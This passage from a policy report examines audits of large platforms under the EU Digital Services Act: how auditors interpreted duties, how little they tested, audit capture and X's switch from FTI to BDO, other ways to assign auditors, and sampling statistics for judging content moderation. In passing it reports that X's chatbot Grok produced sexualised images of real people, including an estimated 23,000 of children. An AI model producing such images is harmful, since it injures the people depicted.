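Some disclaimers had other causes. Nine of the 19 services in the first round had several disclaimers, but the Commission was investigating only seven services. Zalando's auditor, for example, disclaimed the duties on out-of-court disputes because the Commission had not yet published its list of approved dispute bodies. Other auditors in the same position declared the duties out of scope, or passed the platform because it had prepared as far as it could.

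### Whose reading of the law?

Holznagel expected the auditors to explain what each obligation requires. EY's report on Facebook instead copies the text of the law under the heading of audit criteria and adds "management's definition" of a term where Meta has one. EY wrote that Meta was responsible for interpreting the law and defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no instance in the report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

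The form of the reports makes it easy for an auditor to start from the company's verdict and definitions and merely confirm that the two agree. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a report by Google's management on YouTube's compliance and a list of the provisions that management considers fulfilled. The auditor's report comes after these.

Holznagel's best example is Article 38, which requires platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's version does not stay selected. This looks like a breach if "offer" means that users can effectively choose such a feed, but Facebook complies if the option only has to exist somewhere. EY did not raise the problem or say what the article requires, so readers cannot tell whether it considered the stricter reading.

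FTI's audit of X was somewhat better on this point. FTI ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms were in clear and plain language, and it stated the benchmark it used. Critics can therefore dispute the test, which they cannot do when an audit only copies a paragraph of the law.

### How much did the auditors test?

Holznagel found little sign of broad testing, and the reports rarely show which devices, accounts or routes through the menus an auditor tried.

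Solarova and colleagues examined the same problem more systematically in a paper for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They compared four first-round reports, three by EY (on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram) and one by KPMG (on TikTok). They chose three sets of rules that auditors cannot verify from documents alone: users' control over recommendations, the ban on showing minors ads based on profiling, and the ban on using sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation, to target ads. Two researchers read each report in full. For each of the 12 combinations of platform and rule set, the team recorded the methods the auditor described, the evidence cited, any limits the auditor admitted and the conclusion.

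EY wrote that it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings that control them. It reported that the settings influenced the recommendations but did not say by how much. In two nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option to control recommendations existed and was easy to reach. KPMG admitted that it could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audited period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

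The ban on profiled advertising to minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. EY reported that it had validated YouTube's sorting of users into adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. For Meta, reasonable certainty meant the age users had stated. Meta had stopped showing any advertisements to users it identified as minors, which resolves the issue only for children who give their real age.

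To assess the use of sensitive data in ad targeting, EY relied on YouTube's list of permitted targeting options and, for Meta, on contracts that made advertisers responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords. None of these checks can reveal whether an advertiser could combine permitted options to reach, for example, people with a particular illness.

The most troubling result is that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG had admitted the limits of its work, while YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions on claims that the reports did not support. If this pattern is general, platforms get better conclusions when their auditors are vague, and a report is more trustworthy when its auditor admits a gap.

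The evidence for a general pattern is thin, however. EY wrote three of the four reports and KPMG the fourth, so the difference may come from the firms, the platforms or chance. The study leaves out the first-round reports on LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X, and the report on X was the most critical of all. Solarova and colleagues also had only the public versions, and they note that they could analyse what auditors reported doing but not what they actually did. Confidential annexes may contain the missing error rates, but the public, like the researchers, has only the published versions.

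Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares all eight social media reports on a simpler duty. Article 26(2) requires a platform to let users mark their own posts as commercial, for example when a company has paid an influencer to praise its product. The auditors found all eight platforms compliant, but the only procedure they all used was asking the company's own staff. Five examined the code behind the label, and five checked whether other users could see it. Only Deloitte's report on LinkedIn gives a sample size, which was one video. EY's report on Pinterest does not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest advertises to influencers, and seems to describe the labels on ordinary advertisements instead.

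Anyone with a telephone can check compliance with this duty in an afternoon, so the complexity of algorithms can't fully explain the limited testing. The think tank interface adds that no consistent method exists for evaluating an audit's quality, so outsiders have to judge it from descriptions like these.

### Risk assessments and algorithms

Albert reviewed the conclusions of all 19 first-round reports on Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and found that auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether a company had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that matched the formal requirements. At YouTube, EY "inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds, and rationale" for the probability and severity of each risk. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had ever questioned those scores or formed its own view of the risks.

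The audits of the duty to assess new features before launch illustrate a weakness of this approach. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when an assessment is necessary, but they did not name any feature that should have been assessed. Naming one would have required them to say what counts as a "critical impact" on risk.

Caution was understandable in the first year, when there were no settled benchmarks. The rules also focus mainly on how a company carried out its assessment. But they require auditors to analyse whether the company's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and no one can judge effectiveness from a process document. An auditor would have to know, for instance, whether fewer children saw videos about self-harm after the platform changed its recommendations.

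FTI went further with X, finding that it had failed to assess properly how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but did not produce it. FTI also objected that X had counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a protection. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and FTI expected it to consider that leaving them up might also create risk. As Albert notes, most of these are still failures of procedure, and even a critical audit like this can turn a question about harm to society into a checklist.

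In the second round, 32% of reports contained a comment-free positive conclusion on the basic duty to assess risks, and 30% contained one on the duty to reduce them. Comments were more common than such conclusions for both duties. KPMG found that most companies now had a general framework but still struggled to connect their measures to anything measurable.

Holznagel's last criticism is that auditors decline to give assurance on platforms' algorithms. Near the front of its report on YouTube, EY states that it examined algorithms only as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance, and that algorithms may be biased or imprecise. It therefore gives no opinion or other assurance on their design, operation or monitoring. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel reads these statements as the auditors giving up, and argues that possible bias is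 a reason to examine an algorithm.

More charitably, EY may only have been defining the limits of its job. An auditor has to say whether YouTube met its legal duties, and could do so without vouching for every recommendation. That reasoning holds for the duty to explain the main ranking criteria, where EY compared YouTube's public explanation with the system's documentation and code. But Article 34 requires companies to consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk, and an auditor with no opinion on that design has little basis for saying that the company assessed it well.

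### What the reports did reveal

The reports are more useful for their facts than for their verdicts. The auditors published many of the companies' internal benchmarks, including Facebook's threshold of seven infringements a year for repeat offenders. The penalty is a 24-hour block that applies only in the country or region concerned. Holznagel calls the threshold surprisingly friendly to offenders. The reports also showed that Facebook had not defined "without undue delay" for notices from trusted flaggers. Many platforms failed on the duty to handle these notices without undue delay a year later.

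Some findings led to product changes. EY noticed that people who uploaded ordinary videos through YouTube's mobile app could not mark them as paid promotion the way desktop users could. It still judged YouTube compliant but recommended adding the function, and YouTube agreed. FTI recommended that X replace hashtags such as #ad with a label for commercial posts, but X declined, citing FTI's positive conclusion as a reason.

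## Who should appoint, pay and supervise the auditor?

In every DSA audit described so far, the platform chose and paid the auditor. A law could separate these roles, for example by having a regulator choose the auditor and the platform pay. It also matters who sets the auditor's questions, who can force the company to open its records, and who reads the report.

### Five ways to arrange an audit

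| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can compel access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly DSA audit | The company | The company | The law, but the company supplies benchmarks | The auditor has a legal right of access | Regulators in full, the public with redactions |
| UK skilled-person report | Ofcom, or the company with Ofcom's approval | The company | Ofcom | The company must assist by law | Ofcom |
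| AI developer's contract with an evaluator | The developer | The developer or donors | The contract | Usually nobody | The developer, and others if the contract allows |
| Testing by a government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Usually nobody | The government and the developer, sometimes the public |
| Uninvited outside audit | The tester | Donors or research funds | The tester | Nobody | Usually the public |

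In the UK, section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, obtain a report from a "skilled person" about a possible breach of the Act or the risk of one. Ofcom can appoint this person itself or make the company appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays either way, and its staff and contractors must give whatever help the skilled person reasonably needs. Ofcom must obtain such a report before it can order a platform to use approved technology to find terrorist or child abuse material. It is unclear whether Ofcom has completed one yet.

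British financial regulators have had a similar power since 2000 and use it dozens of times a year. One drawback is that the public may learn less from a skilled person's report than from a DSA audit, because the skilled person works for the regulator. In one of the best-known cases, the Financial Conduct Authority had the consultancy Promontory examine how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory finished in 2016, but the regulator published only a summary. The full report came out in 2018, when a parliamentary committee published it.

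Evaluators of AI models depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator who needs access to a company's next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would annoy it. The evaluators are also small. METR has roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo Research roughly 15–20; both are non-profits. An organisation of that size would find it hard to replace a developer that stopped cooperating.

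Government institutes do not need developers' money. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But developers take part voluntarily, so the institute still needs their permission to see anything that isn't public. Governments also tend to test for risks that match their own priorities. They rarely publish much, although Brundage and colleagues single out the UK institute as relatively open.

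Uninvited testers can publish what they like, but they have no right to see internal records. Their work can still be decisive, as the case of X shows.

### X, FTI and BDO

FTI Consulting audited X between March and August 2024. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) records failures on systemic risk and says that X seemed to treat verified accounts and those with many followers differently from others. X's compliance officers had struggled to assert their authority inside the company. FTI also wrote that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had limited the evidence FTI could collect in some areas.

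X answered a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It declined FTI's recommendations on assessing systemic risks and on reducing them, using the same paragraph for both. X argued that it should wait for the Commission's decision, because the Commission was investigating these duties and might read the law differently from FTI. X did act on some smaller points, for example by repairing its contact pages in seven languages and explaining its recommender systems more fully.

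The recommendations X declined included ensuring that its risk assessments covered "all current platform elements" and finding ways to detect and label AI-generated images. FTI did not mention Grok in these two recommendations, and nobody can know whether a better risk assessment would have stopped the chatbot from undressing people in images. But accepting the first recommendation would have made it harder for X to leave Grok out of its later risk reports. By the end of 2025, the Commission had still not decided on X's systemic-risk duties.

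X hired BDO for its second audit. The report X published covers 75 requirements over ten months. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of them. It gave no opinion on the ten under investigation, saying it lacked documents on the Commission's reasons and benchmarks. For the other 14, X had reported no case in which the duty arose, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures.

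Those 14 include the duty to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is hard to believe that X, given its size, had no such users in ten months. Perhaps X suspends them under its own rules and does not count the suspensions under the DSA. A year earlier, FTI had found that X complied with this duty but recommended that it keep better data on repeat offenders.

BDO recommended no measures for X to accept or decline. In its reply, X (2025) stressed that the overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten open points.

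X appears to have replaced a strict auditor with a lenient one, and Albert reads the change this way, but FTI was not strict about everything. The DSA requires large platforms to keep a public, searchable repository of the advertisements they show. Six weeks after the Commission announced its preliminary view that X did not comply with this requirement, FTI concluded that X did comply, with comments.

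The European Commission's decision against X (2026) sets out the evidence, much of it from outsiders. A researcher at a Paris institute took a random sample of 250 advertisements that 151 French users had seen on X, and found only 58% of them in X's advertisement repository. The true share probably lies between 52% and 64%. The research company CheckFirst and the Mozilla Foundation found fewer gaps, but they checked only ten advertisements, all shown to one user the day before. Many of the advertisements missing from the researcher's search came from accounts that had since been suspended or deleted, and a test after one day would rarely catch such gaps.

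The Commission also found that users of the search tool had to wait three minutes and twenty seconds for any report, even an empty one. The tool released the report only after the user's browser had sent 100 requests for it, two seconds apart. When the Commission's testers sent the requests faster, they got the report within seconds.

FTI also wrote that the repository's file of commercial posts was very large because X kept all its data, and suggested deleting older entries. But the Commission found that every entry appeared at least 57 times. FTI had a legal right to inspect X's systems, yet it missed duplication that anyone able to process the 13-gigabyte file could have noticed.

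The case does not prove that X changed auditors to get a milder report. The DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor, and X may have had other reasons, such as price, or FTI may have been unwilling to continue. BDO followed its industry group's guidance, so X would probably have got the same disclaimers from most large accounting firms. The overall opinion also stayed negative.

The case does show that a company can receive a critical audit, decline its main recommendations, and switch to a firm whose industry group advises against judging those duties. X did not have to explain the change publicly, and FTI had no formal occasion to comment on it. By contrast, when a company listed in the US changes auditors, it must report whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed and describe any recent disagreements. The departing auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with that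 account.

It is not yet known whether X's 2026 auditor again withheld its opinion. Scott and Jahangir noted on 1 December that companies had not yet published some of this year's documents. BDO's reason for withholding an opinion is now weaker for five of the ten points, because a Commission decision supplies the reasons and benchmarks that BDO said it lacked. That decision, issued in December 2025, fined X €120 million over deceptive design, the advertising repository and researchers' access to data.

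In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to improve the repository and give researchers access to public data, subject to a separate, independent external audit. According to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission accepted it even though the European Board for Digital Services had found the plan inadequate overall. X has six months to carry it out. Under Article 75 of the DSA, such a plan must name the auditors and set out their methods and timetable. The Commission can therefore reject a plan if it objects to the auditor, but it has no similar power over the choice of auditor for the yearly audit.

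### How audit capture works

Audit capture occurs when an auditor comes to serve the company it examines at the expense of the people who rely on its report. It can happen without bribery or even conscious bias.

The simplest cause of lenient audits is repeat business. Suppose an auditor makes €300,000 a year in profit from a platform and could keep the client for nine more years, for a total of €2.7 million. If a harsh conclusion raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the auditor €540,000 on average. A lenient conclusion costs only the expected penalty for being caught, which is small if nobody inspects the auditor's work.

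An auditor has more to lose by displeasing a client if it also has other contracts with that client. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. The DSA's ban on related services does not cover financial audits, and EY was auditing the accounts of Google's and Facebook's parent companies when it audited YouTube and Facebook under the DSA. A financial audit of a company that size brings in tens of millions of dollars a year.

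Contract terms can also narrow an audit before it starts. BDO's report states that X is responsible for selecting and interpreting the requirements and for developing benchmarks. It also states that, as far as the law permits, BDO accepts responsibility to no one but X unless it has agreed otherwise in writing. The people most likely to suffer from a careless audit, such as X's users, can therefore do little to hold the auditor accountable.

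Some evidence from financial auditing suggests that companies successfully shop for favourable opinions. Earlier researchers had found that companies that changed auditors did not usually get better reports afterwards. But Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors.

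The DSA record is more mixed. Auditors paid by platforms gave nearly every platform a negative overall opinion. Pornhub kept FTI for another year after FTI reached a negative conclusion on protecting minors. Capture, if it exists, seems to affect which questions auditors avoid more than whether they report failures at all.

### The case for company payment

Having companies pay for their own audits has practical advantages. A platform can sign a contract quickly, while a public authority may have to run a tender first. FTI finished its report on X three days after the audited period ended. Companies may also be more open with a firm bound by contract to keep their secrets, although X still withheld material from FTI. Taxpayers don't have to pay for audits of some of the world's richest companies, because the business that creates the risk pays instead.

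Most of these arguments support making the company pay, but they do not require letting it choose the auditor. Under the UK model, Ofcom can select the skilled person and still keep the public cost low. The argument about speed is relevant to who chooses, but a regulator could prepare a list of approved firms in advance and assign one within days.

### Rotation, assignment and pooled fees

Compulsory rotation limits how much future business an auditor can lose by being strict. The DSA already requires it after ten years, and a shorter limit would reduce that potential loss further. But a new auditor knows less about the client. In Italy, where listed companies have had to rotate audit firms since the 1970s, *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after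 a change of auditor.

Requiring X to rotate auditors would not have helped, because X wanted a new auditor anyway. Rotation also does little when firms take a similar approach, as most of the large accounting firms do to duties under investigation. A minimum term might have done more for X, because FTI would have audited it again.

The best evidence for assigning auditors, rather than letting companies choose them, comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories in the comparison group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the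 researchers also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors to factories. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again the next week, but nobody can check as easily whether a platform has done enough to protect elections.

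A regulator that assigns the auditor might also choose one likely to support its case against a company it is already investigating, or the company might claim that it had. Random selection from an approved list would address both problems, but few firms have the skills to do these audits, and some would have to withdraw because they already work for the company.

With a pooled fee, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly. One possible model is the yearly fee that designated services pay for the European Commission's supervision. EU law caps this fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a large service that makes no profit pays nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set the calculation method. A pooled audit fee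 could face similar lawsuits.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and large business customers. An insurer that has to pay for a company's failures wants to know the real risk, but mainly the risk of losses its policy covers, and few policies would cover harm to an election. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model and call for more research.

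### An auditor of auditors

After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The non-profit registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy, and the US securities regulator oversees it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for audits of leading AI developers. That body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The DSA creates no such body, so the Commission can penalise a platform for a poor audit more easily than it can penalise the firm that wrote the audit.

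Inspection seems to make financial auditors stricter. Some countries blocked the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the US, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors open to inspection with those that were not in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Inspection can also catch misconduct. Albert notes that a UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

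Inspection has not made financial audits reliable, however. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, more than 20 years after Congress created the board. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained secret lists of the audits due for inspection, for which it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

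The larger difficulty is that inspectors of platform and AI audits would lack an agreed standard. The PCAOB can check whether an auditor counted the stock in a warehouse properly because accountants broadly agree on how to do it. There is no such agreement on how to test a recommender system, so an inspector might judge auditors by how well they keep their files. A separate inspectorate would also be expensive per audit checked, since only about 25 services are audited under the DSA each year.

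### Protecting outside testers

Uninvited testers avoid most of the conflicts of interest described above, but companies can shut them out or sue them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on the platform. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over its research on hate speech. A US judge dismissed the suit in 2024, but the group had to pay for its defence. The group later estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children, a figure Vergnolle cites as evidence of the scale of the scandal.

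Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", meaning legal protection for good-faith testers who follow accepted practices. They point out that some tests only work if the company doesn't know about them. If the company gives a tester a special account, for example, the tester cannot find out whether the company would catch an ordinary user who spreads a harmful project across several accounts. A tester who works without the company's knowledge may have to break its terms of use.

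X's plan includes a limited protection of this kind. According to Tech Policy Press, X will state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data. The protection excludes journalists and campaigners who don't qualify, and it doesn't cover tests of Grok's private answers.

Lawmakers also have to define good faith without protecting people who steal data or abuse a model and call it research. Criminal law is a further problem, because someone who tests whether a chatbot will produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does, even if the company's terms allow the test. In November 2025, the British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers. Such an exemption again raises the question of who chooses the auditor, because the government decides whom to authorise.

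## What data are needed to judge a content-moderation system?

Each question about moderation needs its own data, so even an auditor with no conflict of interest can reach the wrong conclusion from records that don't fit the question.

| Question | Data needed | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Were removals right? | A random sample of removals, with the post, its context and the rule applied | The number of removals |
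| What did the platform miss? | A random sample of posts left up, preferably with classifier scores | Posts that users reported |
| Does it treat languages or groups differently? | Both samples, labelled by language and group | An average for all users |
| Do appeals work? | Case histories that link each removal to the complaint and its outcome | The share of appeals that succeed |
| What does the recommender amplify? | Logs of what users saw, or tests with simulated accounts | A description of the ranking criteria |

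Auditors without the DSA's legal right of access have to negotiate for these data or use public substitutes.

### Wrongful removals and missed posts

Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts in a month and 5,000 of them break the rules. The platform removes 4,000 posts, 3,600 of which broke the rules. Its precision is 3,600/4,000, or 90%, and its recall is 3,600/5,000, or 72%. It has wrongly removed 400 posts and missed 1,400 that broke the rules.

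An auditor doesn't know these totals and has to estimate them. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, takes little work to estimate. The auditor draws 400 removals at random, and reviewers check each post against the version of the rule in force when it was removed. If they find that 360 removals were correct, the estimated precision is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or about 3 percentage points. At 30 seconds a post, the review takes a little over three hours.

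Recall is harder to estimate because only about one in 700 of the 996,000 posts that stayed up is a missed post. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 14 of them, but chance could easily make it 7 or 21. Applied to all the posts that stayed up, this gives a range of about 660 to 2,120 missed posts, and a recall between roughly 63% and 84%. With counts this small, a more exact method lowers the recall range by a percentage point or two. Reviewing the sample takes 83 hours, and the resulting estimate is more than three times as uncertain as the one for precision.

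The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends mainly on how many violations the reviewers find, not how many posts they read. To estimate recall to within 3 points, they would need to find more than 150 violations, which means reading over 100,000 posts.

Reviewers' mistakes also distort the results more when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly label one in every 1,000 harmless posts as a violation, they add ten false violations to the 14 real ones in the sample of 10,000. The estimated recall then falls from 72% to about 60%, even though the platform's moderation has not changed.

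### Using the classifier's scores

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of posts an auditor has to review. The auditor divides the posts into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. The platform's classifier has usually scored the posts already, so the auditor can use those scores to form the groups and sample more heavily where violations are most likely.

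Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring posts left up contain 1,100 of the 1,400 missed violations, and the other 976,000 contain the remaining 300. If the auditor reviews 2,000 posts from the first group and 8,000 from the second, the total is still 10,000, but the 95% range for recall narrows to roughly 66% to 79%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring posts, because a sample of 8,000 would contain only two or three violations. Auditors still need to sample these posts because they include the classifier's worst failures, such as threats it missed in a language it was barely trained on.

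To group posts by the platform's classifier scores and sample from each group, an auditor needs the score of every post, including those the platform never acted on. Outsiders can't see these scores, and a platform may not have kept them. An auditor who has the posts but not the scores can train a separate classifier to group the posts. A poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient, but it doesn't bias the result as long as the auditor samples at random from every group.

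### What the auditors sampled

Sekwenz and colleagues compared how the first DSA risk assessments and audit reports, covering 19 services, described their samples. When more than 250 cases were available, EY typically tested 25, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. When there were fewer, it typically tested 10% of the cases, with a minimum of five. KPMG used random samples, which were larger for controls it considered riskier. Deloitte combined statistical sampling with its own judgement and mentioned mathematical models without naming them. Deloitte tested 16 notices in its audit of Zalando.

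Accountants often use samples of about 25 to test controls. If none of the 25 cases contains an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 11%. That may be enough to show that a program sends confirmation messages, but the sample is far too small to measure moderation accuracy. In the example above, a sample of 25 removals would estimate precision only to within about 12 percentage points, and a sample of 25 posts left up would have a 3.5% chance of including any violations. EY's reports also don't make clear which attributes it tested in its samples, so readers can't tell whether it used them to measure accuracy.

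Some companies sample more than their auditors do. Snapchat draws a random sample every day to estimate how much of its content breaks the rules. YouTube has people review random samples for violations its software missed, but its risk assessment doesn't give the sample size. LinkedIn regularly samples accounts and posts to check the precision of its automated moderation, but it can learn little from this about what the software misses. An auditor could save much of the cost by having independent reviewers recheck part of a company's existing random sample, after confirming that the company drew it at random.

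Sekwenz and colleagues recommend choosing a separate sample for each risk. For an election, the auditor would collect posts from the weeks before the vote, in the languages of the country concerned. Timing also matters because posts disappear. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter that found about 2% of posts became unavailable each month during the first year and a half. At that rate, an auditor who collected public posts at the end of the audited year would miss about a fifth of the oldest ones, and probably a larger share of those that broke the rules.

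Their second recommendation is legal content analysis, in which reviewers apply a written list of legal tests, called a codebook, to every post in the sample. They did not try this method on a platform's posts, so its cost and reliability in a real audit are unknown.

### When reviewers disagree

All the calculations above assume that someone knows which posts break the rules. But reviewers often disagree, especially about whether a post is illegal. Sekwenz and colleagues give the example of a reply that reads "yes, let's do that", which is harmless alone but may break the rules beneath an antisemitic post. A post that repeats an insult to object to it may seem to break the rules if the reviewer sees only that post.

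They suggest that at least two people judge each post independently and that the auditor measure their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The correction matters when violations are rare. If each reviewer calls 5% of posts illegal, the two would agree on 90.5% of posts by chance. Reviewers who agree on 95% therefore have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, which is less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

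A "Moderation Decision Supervisory Team" of experts on the risk would then decide the disputed cases. Who sits on this team can change the result. The company's reading of its own rules deserves some weight if it published the rule in question and applies it consistently, but its reading of criminal law has no such authority. Only a court can make a binding decision on whether a post is illegal, and no court will rule on 400 posts for an audit. The best substitute is probably a panel of lawyers from the country concerned who don't know what the platform decided.

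The auditor should also publish how many cases its reviewers disagreed on. Suppose two reviewers agree that 348 of 400 removals were right and 28 were wrong, but disagree on the other 24. Precision is then 87% if all the disputed removals were wrong and 93% if all were right. This range is as wide as the one from sampling error, but a larger sample wouldn't narrow it.

### Languages, groups and appeals

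An overall error rate can hide a failure that affects few users. If 1% of removals are in Slovak, a random sample of 400 removals will contain about four Slovak ones. The auditor therefore needs a separate sample for each language, and the samples must be large to compare error rates between languages. If 15% of removals are mistaken in one language and 10% in another, the auditor must review nearly 700 removals in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

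Auditors need a rule for labelling a post's language, since a single TikTok video may combine German text, French speech and English hashtags. Comparing groups of users is harder. EU data-protection law restricts records of users' religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, so auditors often can't compare users directly. Reviewers can instead label the group that a post is about.

An auditor can also feed the classifier sentences that differ only in the group they name. HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 test cases for hate-speech detection, is one source of such sentences. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses it to illustrate how an auditor could group posts by meaning. Testing with these sentences requires no personal data, but it doesn't measure how often real users write them or what human reviewers do with them.

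To assess appeals, the auditor needs records that follow each case from the first decision to the last. Suppose a platform removes 4,000 posts, users appeal 300 of the removals, and the platform restores 100 posts. A third of the appeals succeeded, but the share of all removals that were wrong may be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The success rate also doesn't show whether the platform rejected good appeals.

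With linked records, an auditor can trace what happened to posts that independent reviewers think were wrongly removed. If users appealed 120 of 400 such removals and the platform restored 80 of the posts, the appeals system corrected 20% of the errors. The records should also show when each post was restored, because a post about a protest is of little use to its author if it reappears a week after the event.

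### What the recommender shows people

A sample of missed posts doesn't show how many people saw each one, so the auditor also needs logs of which posts the platform showed, to what kinds of users, when and in what position. To measure amplification, the auditor needs a baseline as well. If 2% of the videos in teenagers' feeds promote extreme dieting, the auditor has to estimate what the share would be under a different ranking, such as newest first. Platforms regularly test ranking changes on randomly chosen users, and the results can supply the comparison.

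Without logs, the auditor has to infer the recommender's behaviour from outside. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists five ways to audit a recommender, including reading its code, scraping public pages, running simulated accounts and collecting data from volunteers. Most studies use outputs, which show what a recommender does but little about why. Code helps explain why, but an auditor can't tell from code alone what the recommender will show, because that also depends on its training data and on how people use it.

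### A simulated-user test, step by step

In a behavioural test with simulated users, the tester creates accounts that differ in one respect, makes them behave alike and compares what the platform shows them. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues sketch such a test for the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. One set of accounts would represent users aged 14–17 and another users aged 18–25, with the same mix of interests, genders and locations. Each account would browse for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the minors' accounts didn't receive significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

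That last rule is doubtful. The law bans profiled advertising to minors altogether, so a platform that showed minors half as much of it as adults would still break the law. A small test might also find no significant difference because it recorded too few advertisements.

The team then ran a version of the test on TikTok in December 2025 with a better comparison, as Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, report. It had six steps:

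1. They paired an account aged 16 or 17 with one aged 20 or 21, and gave each pair one interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. All the accounts appeared to be in Germany.
2. For a day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and saved matching videos.
3. For ten days, the two accounts in each pair browsed TikTok at the same time for an hour a day. They engaged with videos on their topic and skipped the rest.
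4. An AI model classified every video as a paid advertisement, a creator's labelled promotion, an unlabelled promotion or neither, and identified the topic of each promotion.
5. Two researchers checked 113 of the classifications and agreed with the model on about 90% of them. They dropped the politics pair because the model handled its videos badly.
6. They compared how often promotions matched an account's interest with how often the same topic appeared for accounts of the same age with other interests.

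The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were promotions of some kind.

| | Minors' accounts | Adults' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements that TikTok was paid to show | 28 | 515 |
| Share matching the account's interest | 14% | 21% |
| Creators' promotions, labelled or not | 237 | 566 |
| Share matching the account's interest | 92% | 80% |

The team concluded that TikTok complies with the ban, which covers only advertisements that someone pays the platform to show. But the minors' accounts saw just 28 of these, too few to rule out profiling. Three of the seven shown to the young gaming fan were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. This difference was statistically significant in the researchers' test, although they rightly warn against relying on so few cases. Under an exact test, which suits small numbers better, chance alone would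 produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. It is clearer that TikTok showed minors far fewer paid advertisements than it showed adults.

Creators' promotions matched the minors' interests 84 to 93 percentage points more often than the baseline. The team sees this as a gap in the law, since influencers can reach children with closely matched promotions that the ban doesn't cover. An auditor could correctly pass TikTok on the ban while children still see many promotions matched to their interests. The result doesn't show that TikTok singles out minors for advertising, because adults' accounts had a similar pattern and the recommender may treat an unlabelled promotion like any other video. An account that likes every make-up video will get more make-up videos, and many of those sell something.

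### How far to trust simulated accounts

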